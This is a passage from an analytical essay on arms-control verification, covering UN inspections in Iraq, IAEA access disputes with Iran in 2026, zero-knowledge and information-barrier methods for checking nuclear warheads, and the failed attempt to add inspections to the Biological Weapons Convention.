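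The first of these operations is well established. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials confirmed intercepting Iraqi communications and acknowledged receiving intelligence from inspectors, which they described as a by-product of the inspectors' work. The evidence for the secret microwave operation comes from unnamed officials and classified documents. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but refused to discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

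The press accounts also disagreed about who had planted what. An article published by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) notes that one newspaper described a single CIA spy, while Time wrote about military intelligence operatives. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his organisation had facilitated any spying. He could have been sincere but mistaken, since according to Gellman, Washington had hidden one operation from UNSCOM.

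UNSCOM had lost access to Iraq before the main revelations appeared. Its inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq responded to the strikes by refusing to let them back, according to Inter Press Service. The article from the Federation of American Scientists is therefore too simple in arguing that the revelations ended UNSCOM, though they probably made it much harder to argue that Iraq should readmit the same organisation. According to a *Washington Post* passage quoted by Mother Jones (1999), American officials had foreseen the danger of discrediting international arms control and decided to take the risk.

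### How UNMOVIC tried to be independent

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and continued to pay them, whereas UNMOVIC hired most of its people on UN contracts. It kept roughly a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. The change made expertise harder to obtain, because few people have ever made chemical or biological weapons, and governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts in its early years.

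UNSCOM's finances improved in 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 percent of the revenue from UN-supervised Iraqi oil sales. UNMOVIC inherited this income and used it to buy most of its own equipment. It also bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show details 60 centimetres across, so it depended less on images from governments. It still accepted flights by American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft.

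The largest change was that UNMOVIC would accept intelligence from governments but give none in return. All of it had to go through either the chairman or a single office. Governments that share intelligence usually want to know whether it was any good, so the one-way rule may have discouraged some from sharing, and UNMOVIC could not tell how much they withheld.

The new rules limited what inspectors could hand over, but a capable government could still listen in. A member state supplied encryption for some of the inspectors' messages. The inspectors recognised that certain countries could probably break it at considerable cost, but their priority was to keep Iraq from reading them. This was a significant gap for a body that existed partly because of American eavesdropping.

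The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the new design emphasized supervising the chairman more than controlling Iraq. UNMOVIC's independence did not get it into the country. It began inspections only in November 2002, as American troops were gathering in the Gulf.

### What the inspectors reported in 2003, and what a later search found

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. In a working document of 6 March, UNMOVIC sorted the unresolved questions into 29 groups. In most groups the inspectors lacked convincing evidence, and in a few the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. The inspectors submitted a programme of further work on 19 March, and the American-led invasion began within hours.

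The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American organisation with more than a thousand staff, then searched the country with no hostile government to obstruct it. It published its main report in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman.

| Programme | UN inspectors, early 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revived programme | The programme ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
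| Chemical | No stockpile found, but bombs, shells and VX unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and only some old munitions remained |
| Biological | No active programme found, but doubts about the destruction of anthrax and other agents | Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, with no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996 |
| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 70 | Iraq had been developing missiles with longer ranges than the UN allowed |

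The inspectors did well in this comparison. They found the one significant violation, in missiles, and did not claim that the missing chemical and biological weapons existed. Governments that favoured war treated the gaps in Iraq's accounts as signs of hidden weapons, but most came from the undocumented destruction of weapons in 1991. A more careful search could not have filled those gaps, because the records no longer existed.

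The inspectors missed some things. Iraqi scientists did not admit until 2004, when they told the Iraq Survey Group, that they had destroyed bulk biological agent at a site Iraq had never declared. But UNMOVIC concluded in 2007 that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate.

UNMOVIC also argues that inspections deterred Iraq from rearming. Iraq pursued banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped when full monitoring began, and resumed such work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC had an interest in this conclusion, and sanctions and the threat of bombing also restrained Iraq. Still, the timing fits UNMOVIC's claim, and Kamel and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that the system had deterred Iraq.

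### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991 Iraq had also deceived the IAEA. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards, the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. In practice these checks concentrated on material states had declared. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, while scientists in other buildings there worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium. There was no sign of this programme in the accounts for the declared material.

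The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign on top of ordinary safeguards. A state that signs must tell inspectors about more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and trade in specialised equipment. Secret programmes need these things too, so inspectors can look for signs of one by comparing the declarations with each other and with satellite images and suppliers' records.

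The protocol also extends inspectors' access to any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or within two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Elsewhere, they can take swabs and other environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Under the protocol's managed access rules, the state can protect commercial secrets and information that might help someone else build a bomb, as long as inspectors can still resolve their question.

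These powers are much narrower than UNSCOM's, and a state can refuse to sign, which is a large part of why so many states have accepted them. UNSCOM's right to go anywhere followed Iraq's military defeat, and UNMOVIC thought that right was unlikely to serve as a blueprint for future inspections.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Ordinary safeguards continued, but inspectors lost access to many of the workshops and records that those safeguards don't cover. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by that November. But a second war began on 28 February 2026.

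By mid-November 2026 the only recent inspection was a September visit to the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. When the first strikes began, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further, to the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb, that could be enough for up to ten weapons. The agency does not know where the uranium is now, and it says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council.

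Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. Iran's diplomats in Vienna say the IAEA has never documented the diversion of a single gram. Both this claim and the agency's statement can be true, since nobody can document a diversion at a site they cannot enter.

Iranian officials accuse the agency of giving Israel sensitive information, including information that identified scientists whom assassins later killed. Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief*, an account sympathetic to Iran, repeats this accusation without offering evidence. It also reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, denies that the agency leaked information used to target scientists. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports that in November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi passes information to Iran's enemies.

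Iran also accused Grossi of publicly disclosing confidential information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. He said in Washington that the plant was underground and that inspectors had not yet visited it, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the attacks prevented a visit planned for the next day. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, which limits what he could have disclosed.

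Iran's foreign ministry also complains that IAEA reports reach Western media before their official release, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This complaint is easier to support, since news agencies were quoting the confidential November report on 13 November, the day it was dated. But the IAEA sends these reports to its member states, any of which could pass them on, so an early news story does not show that inspectors are giving raw data to Israel.

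On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war is definitively over and Iran's conditions are met. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to inspect them to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The argument is convenient for a government that may have uranium to hide, but it does not depend on leaks. The United States sits on the agency's board, so it would receive an honest report that the uranium had survived and could use it to choose which sites to bomb again. Staffing rules like UNMOVIC's would not remove this severe form of the transparency-security trade-off. Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return, but Iran has not publicly accepted a timetable.

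## Checking a nuclear warhead without learning its design

The transparency-security trade-off also affects the dismantling of nuclear warheads, even when both sides want inspections to succeed. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle a thousand warheads each. Either could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons, so an inspector has to confirm that each object is genuine. The natural way is to measure the radiation the object emits or blocks. But a measurement good enough to expose a fake would also show what a real warhead contains and how its parts fit together.

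The host (the country that owns the warheads) has strong reasons to keep their design secret. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that design details could help other states or groups build better weapons, and that a rival who could model the host's warheads might weaken the host's deterrent. Many people also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear states from disclosing such information, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

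### What New START counted

New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, signed in 2010, avoided the problem. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range weapons ready for use, and required on-site inspections and regular notifications. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that deployed warheads belong to missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. Neither country had to prove that its deployed warheads were real, because deploying fakes would only have weakened its own forces.

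New START did not count strategic warheads in storage, tactical (short-range) weapons or retired warheads. The United States and Russia had 2,893 deployed warheads between them in the last data they exchanged, according to Kowitt and colleagues. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* quotes estimates that their stockpiles together contain about 8,000 warheads, so the treaty covered just over a third of them.

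In 2023 Russia stopped admitting inspectors and exchanging data under New START, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, though both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension", according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). President Trump wants China to join a new treaty, but China refuses. In late September Peskov was still saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

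If a treaty also covered stored and tactical weapons, inspectors would need a way to check the warheads themselves, because they could not rely on counting missiles and bombers.

### Information barriers

The older solution is an information barrier. An instrument takes a detailed measurement, a computer analyses it, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

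The computer can make two kinds of check. An attribute check looks for properties both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on checks that covered only the presence of plutonium, its minimum mass and its mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight). However, the host knows exactly what a fake needs to pass, and the list of attributes may also reveal something about the design.

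A template check compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. This makes cheating much harder, because a fake has to match the reference in everything the instrument measures. The two sides don't have to agree on what makes something a warhead, but the measurements are more detailed and so more sensitive.

With either check, both sides have to trust the box between the detector and the lights. The host worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement. The inspector worries that the host, who usually keeps the equipment between inspections, has added a hidden feature that turns the light green for a fake. Opening the box does not resolve these worries. A modern chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, and Kowitt and colleagues say that current inspection methods cannot rule out that some of them do something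 undeclared. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger components are easier to check, but each side would still have to trust the software.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers began to develop in the 1980s. An ordinary proof shows why a statement is true. For example, writing 391 = 17 × 23 proves that 391 is not prime, but it also reveals the factors. A zero-knowledge proof would show that 391 is not prime and reveal nothing else.

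Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals are equal, he accepts that the bags held the same number.

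Bob learns almost nothing about the bags, because each total includes a random number that he doesn't know. If he counts 48,213 marbles in each bucket, the bags might have held 100 marbles or 300. Alice would find it hard to cheat. If her bags held 100 and 105 marbles, she would need a pair of buckets that differed by five in the other direction, and Bob would have to leave that pair unopened. The chance of this is one in ten, and Bob can lower it by asking her to repeat the procedure.

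Digital versions rely heavily on repetition. In a standard example, each round has a 50 percent chance of exposing a liar, so a liar has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty rounds, which a computer can run in seconds.

### The protocol for warheads

*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, applies the same idea to warheads. The three published their protocol in *Nature* in 2014. A generator fires fast neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form a picture of the object's inside, much like an X-ray.

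The detectors contain no electronics. Each is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles accumulate in the gel from one exposure to the next, so the host can partly fill a detector with them in advance.

The protocol has six main steps:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at a deployment site. Guards and seals protect it on the way to the inspection facility, where sealed containers hide both it and the objects to be tested.
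2. The two sides agree on a number, *N*<sub>max</sub>, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to be measured.
4. The host, working alone, prepares a pair of detectors for each position. Each detector in the pair gets a preload, which is the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would leave missing. The host covers the detectors so that nobody can see the preload.
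5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the test object.
6. The neutron source runs, and both sides count the bubbles.

At every position the host aims for

$$N_{\text{preload}} + N_{\text{expected}} = N_{\text{max}}$$

Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 10,000 and a genuine warhead lets 3,000 counts through to a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 7,000 counts, so the total after the measurement should be about 10,000. Counts of independent random events typically vary by the square root of their average, so the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is about 100. A fake that lets through 3,300 counts would give a total of 10,300, which is three standard deviations too high.

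A single detector reading that is three standard deviations off would not prove much. Glaser and colleagues simulated an array of 367 detectors, and with that many, about one reading would be that far off by chance. The inspector therefore tests the whole pattern. One simple method is to average the squared differences between the readings and *N*<sub>max</sub>. For a genuine warhead, this average should be about *N*<sub>max</sub>.

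Large counts make small differences easier to see. If every count in the example were ten times smaller, the fake would give 1,030 instead of 1,000. The noise would be about 32, enough to hide the difference.

### What the inspector learns from a pass

When a genuine warhead passes the test, the inspector sees numbers that vary by about 100 around 10,000. Both sides agreed on 10,000 beforehand, and that figure determines how much the numbers vary. The inspector could have produced the same kind of data with a random number generator, so they learn nothing new about the design from the measurement.

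The preload has to vary randomly for this to work. If the host put exactly 7,000 bubbles in the detector every time, only the 3,000 counts that passed through the warhead would vary, and the total would vary by only about 55. After enough repetitions, an inspector could infer the 3,000 from that variation and learn how much that part of the warhead blocks. When the preload varies randomly in the same way as the measurement, the total varies by about 100 at every position, whatever is in the container.

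This protection applies only if the host follows the rules. If the test object is a fake, the totals depart from *N*<sub>max</sub> in a way that reveals how the fake differs from the real warhead, so cheating puts the host's own secrets at risk.

### Why the host cannot easily cheat

The host could try to hide a fake by giving its detector a matching preload. In the example, the fake lets through 300 extra counts, so the host would prepare one honest detector with 7,000 bubbles and one rigged detector with 6,700. Whether this works depends on the inspector's choice.

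| Inspector's choice | Total on the reference warhead | Total on the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Honest detector on the reference, rigged one on the fake | 7,000 + 3,000 = 10,000 | 6,700 + 3,300 = 10,000 |
| Rigged detector on the reference, honest one on the fake | 6,700 + 3,000 = 9,700 | 7,000 + 3,300 = 10,300 |

The host cannot predict the inspector's choice. If the inspector assigns whole arrays of detectors at once, a cheating host escapes detection half the time in a single round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. If the inspector instead chooses separately for every pair, ten rigged pairs would all end up where the host needs them only once in about a thousand attempts.

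Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds when there are *n* objects, including one genuine reference. If β is the chance that a mismatched object passes anyway, the host's chance of escaping detection in one round is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With ten objects and β of 10 percent, the chance of cheating undetected is 19 percent. That may be low enough to deter a government from trying, especially if the inspector can repeat the test, but it is far higher than cryptographers would normally accept.

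### Laboratory tests

Glaser and colleagues first tested the protocol in a computer simulation of a British Test Object, a set of concentric shells that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging systems. In the simulated fake, lead replaced 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. They set the test so that it wrongly failed 5 percent of genuine objects, which the inspector would then retest. With the squared-difference method, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 percent of fakes. Other statistical methods needed up to 150.

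Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They exposed each pattern ten times for about four minutes and added up the results, which gave an *N*<sub>max</sub> of about 1,200.

The matching pattern passed, with deviations of a size that chance alone would produce 47 percent of the time. The test easily exposed three fakes: a mirror image, a pattern with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect because a genuine object would deviate as much 1.3 percent of the time. An inspector who accepted 5 percent false alarms would have caught it, but one who accepted only 1 percent would have passed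 it. Larger counts would presumably have distinguished this fake from a genuine object. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

Isotopes are also hard to distinguish with fast neutrons. A host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with less valuable reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a test at MIT of a method that addresses this problem. Each isotope absorbs photons (particles of light, here with energies similar to those of X-rays) at characteristic energies and then re-emits them. A photon beam passes through the object and strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors record the photons the foil emits. The more of an isotope the object contains, the weaker the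 foil's signal at that isotope's energies.

The host keeps the composition of the foil secret, so the inspector cannot tell how much of the signal depends on the object and how much on the foil. But if the same foil gives the same signal for the reference object and the test object, the two objects probably contain the same isotopes in the same amounts.

In the MIT experiment, the genuine object was a stack of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic, and the fakes contained lead. Each measurement took about an hour. Fakes in which lead replaced all the uranium differed from the genuine object by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. A fake with half the uranium replaced differed by 4.6. When the team measured the genuine object again the next day, the result differed from the first by 1.7, mainly because the beam had drifted.

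An alarm set at three standard deviations would have caught every fake and cleared the genuine object. An alarm set at five would produce fewer false alarms but would have missed the half-lead fake. Neither the Princeton experiment nor the MIT one tested enough objects to measure an error rate directly. The error rates are estimates based on the statistics of the noise, and a drifting beam can make them too optimistic.

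Real warheads are thicker, and their isotopes give weaker signals. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one model of a uranium warhead in 15 to 20 minutes per angle. The most difficult plutonium model would take about five hours.

The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector receives a detailed spectrum instead of a yes or no. With several isotope signals and some simplifying assumptions, the inspector might be able to solve for the warhead's contents. The host can guard against this by adding plates of the same materials, in secret thicknesses, to the object. The inspector could then at best calculate the total for the warhead and plates, which gives only an upper limit for the warhead.

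### Newer work in 2025 and 2026

Kowitt and colleagues returned to the information barrier and built one without chips or software. It uses about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Sensitive signals appear in only 15 of them. The host and the inspector could agree on the design and buy the parts almost anywhere.

The device times neutrons as they travel from a source through the object to a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, so the device counts neutrons in a window around that energy and in another where uranium has little effect. It discards everything else before anyone can record it, and displays the count on a row of lights. As in the MIT experiment, a foil of undisclosed thickness hides the object's exact composition.

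In the test, the ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. That result used only data from days when the neutron source was stable. On another day, count rates for identical set-ups varied by more than 15 percent. The team has not yet tested plutonium, realistic shapes, or fakes with the right materials in the wrong arrangement.

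Each side would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the parts. Under one proposal, the inspector would supply *n* copies of the equipment and the host would take apart all but two. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. This is the chance that both rigged copies survive if the inspector rigs exactly two. A single rigged copy would survive 20 percent of the time, so the 2 percent figure is reassuring only if the host can compare the two remaining copies and spot a difference.

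In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a related zero-knowledge scheme that uses deep learning. This is mildly encouraging, given that China rejects negotiations for now. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

### Where a trusted reference comes from

A template check proves only that objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that the objects could all match one another and also match an empty container. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to trust that at least one of them is a warhead.

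The usual suggestion is for an inspector to visit a randomly chosen launch site without warning and take a warhead from a missile on active duty as the reference. This is persuasive because the host would have to leave fakes on its working missiles to defeat it. But each type of warhead needs its own reference, and the method works poorly for tactical weapons in storage and retired types no longer on any missile, which New START left out. Vavrek and colleagues consider the choice of reference an open question, partly because it depends on classified knowledge of how each country handles its stockpile.

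The inspector then has to be sure that nobody swaps the reference warhead. In the protocol of Glaser and colleagues, it has to be available at every later inspection, which could mean years of seals and guards around a live weapon in the host's territory. The MIT method can compare new objects with a stored measurement, so it does not need the warhead again, but the foil must stay exactly the same and both sides would have to guard it. A warhead that has passed inspection also needs protection until it is dismantled, or the host could replace it with a fake.

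### Leaks through errors

The Sandia reviewers also worry that errors in the test could reveal the design. If the container is slightly out of position, the counts rise on one side of each internal edge and fall on the other, revealing a faint outline of the design. A small recurring bias could become visible over many inspections, even if each test passes. In the extreme case, the neutron source fails to switch on, and the inspector sees the 7,000 preloaded bubbles and can work out the missing 3,000.

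The detectors might leak information too. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser asks whether someone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If so, the inspector could count the two kinds separately. Philippe and colleagues also assume that the inspector never measures how radioactive the detectors have become, because the measurement might reveal how long the host had exposed them.

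One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector can see that some totals are wrong but not which part of the image they come from. Another is for the host to check that the neutron source delivered the right dose before revealing the results. But this would also let the host withhold evidence of cheating, which would weaken the protection that the inspector's random choice provides.

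The standard way to reduce errors in cryptography is to repeat a test, but a single measurement on a warhead may take hours. Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. A failed test would also have political consequences, and a host might fail one on purpose to keep its rivals uncertain.

### Warheads that nobody declares

These methods check only the objects that the host presents. A country could dismantle a thousand genuine warheads in front of inspectors, pass every test, and hide another two hundred in a tunnel. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar difficulty when they had to start from Iraq's own declared totals.

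*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a protocol that could let treaty partners check each other's warhead records without reading them. Each side makes a cryptographic commitment to its records, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner cannot change the contents later, and nobody else can read them until the owner opens it. Zero-knowledge proofs then show that the hidden records comply with the treaty. The project has produced a working prototype and a simulation but has not used the protocol on real stockpiles.

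If inspectors later found a warhead that was not in the committed records, the host could not claim it had declared the warhead all along. That would make it riskier to move or deploy a secret warhead. But the proof covers only what the host entered in the records, so inspectors would still have to find any warhead the host left out.

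## The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons programmes and has 189 member states, according to The Washington Times (2025), but no inspectors check whether they comply. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, compares the convention to a gentleman's agreement. Unlike a warhead, a hidden biological weapons programme can be hard to recognise even when someone finds it, because it may consist of a few vials in a freezer and the same steel tanks that vaccine makers use.

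### What the convention bans

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread these agents. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. This wording also covers pathogens that nobody has made yet. However, an inspector who found a flask of anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

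The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, as it had during the test ban talks. Western governments did not press very hard for them. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners thought them unreliable next to nuclear weapons, so there seemed to be little to lose from an unverified ban.

A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The only such complaint came from Russia, which in 2022 accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation by three votes to two, with ten abstentions. Members also agreed in the 1980s to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many never send one.

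### What the Soviet Union did with its promise

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and other civilian products. Together with the military's own institutes, it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year. He also said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If many of his colleagues thought the same, the treaty had also failed to reassure the Soviet side that the United States was complying.

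In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but the United States had no right to inspect it. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson investigated in the city and mapped where the victims had been on one day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

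As in Iraq, a defector revealed much of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense in a civilian programme, including chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it the following year, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits petered out in the mid-1990s before foreign experts had entered Russia's military laboratories.

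These visits suggest that experienced inspectors can recognise a large weapons programme behind a civilian front, at least when a defector has told them where to look. But the inspectors on these visits could not make the Soviet government admit what they had seen, or get into the most suspicious sites.

### The attempt to add inspections

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite imaging and reviews of scientific publications, could be done from a distance. Others, such as interviews, equipment checks, record audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff, required access to a site. The group reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make cheating harder to hide.

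Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol, an additional agreement that would have created an inspectorate. They disagreed about basic points. In a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which put unsettled wording in brackets, the brackets surrounded even the word "verification" in "verification protocol". In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text with three main elements:

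- Members would have to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites.
- Inspectors would make short visits to declared sites chosen at random. The host would get about two weeks' notice and would decide how much to show.
- Any member could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, including at places nobody had declared.

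During these years several governments ran trial inspections at real sites. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine factory, and Britain ran practice inspections of its own. Inspectors in these exercises could generally form a reasonable picture of whether a site's equipment, staff and records fitted its stated purpose. Much of the useful evidence came from walking around, reading documents and asking questions, because a false story has to be consistent with everything inspectors see, read and hear. Hosts could usually protect commercial secrets by covering labels or withholding parts of documents. Sampling was more contentious because a swab can pick up a company's production strain, which may be the most valuable thing it owns.

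The trials are better evidence about the burden of inspections than about their ability to detect violations. The hosts ran legitimate sites and mostly wanted the exercise to work, so the results cannot show how often inspectors would miss a weapons programme. Industry specialists assembled by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the visits in the draft protocol would be too short, and the teams too small, to judge a complicated plant.

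### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His government argued that the protocol would neither improve verification nor do much to deter cheats, who could avoid declaring a secret site or clean it before a visit. It also argued that visits would endanger the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies, and that the protocol might weaken export controls on biological equipment. The negotiators had been working from two texts, Tóth's and an older one full of brackets. The United States implicitly rejected both, according to CBW Events, a reporting service on biological and chemical weapons diplomacy. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

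Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that no one had promised it would catch every violator. They argued that compulsory declarations would force a violator either to lie in writing or to expose a site to visits, and that the possibility of an investigation would make a large programme riskier. They also noted that the draft let hosts restrict access, and that American chemical companies already accepted inspections under a different treaty. Some of the weaknesses the United States criticised were there because it had asked for weaker visits.

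The same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive if, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum level of monitoring is above the maximum level of openness. The United States did not establish how large that gap was, or whether a modest improvement in detection would have been worth the drawbacks.

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out how easily someone else could do it. The factory made only harmless bacteria, and the government called this and related projects defensive. Opponents of inspections could cite it as a sign that inspectors would struggle to find a small plant, while supporters could cite it as a sign that the United States was doing work it would have found awkward to declare.

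### Fermenters and missile silos

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, but technologies differ in how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and in how deeply they are integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces.

A missile silo is easy to distinguish because it is a large fixed structure with no ordinary civilian use, and a satellite can count silos without seeing much else. War on the Rocks contrasts this with a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector has to get close to a fermenter to learn its purpose, and the surrounding factory is full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, poor distinguishability raises the minimum level of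 monitoring and deep integration lowers the maximum.

Growth makes fermenters harder still to check. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves it. But if a bacterium divides every 30 minutes and has enough nutrients, then after ten hours one cell has become

$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ cells}$$

A billion cells, which fit in a small vial, could become a million billion overnight, roughly enough to fill a 1,000-litre fermenter at an ordinary density. Counting a state's stock would therefore prove very little, because the state could destroy all but a vial of it before an inspection and regrow the rest afterwards.

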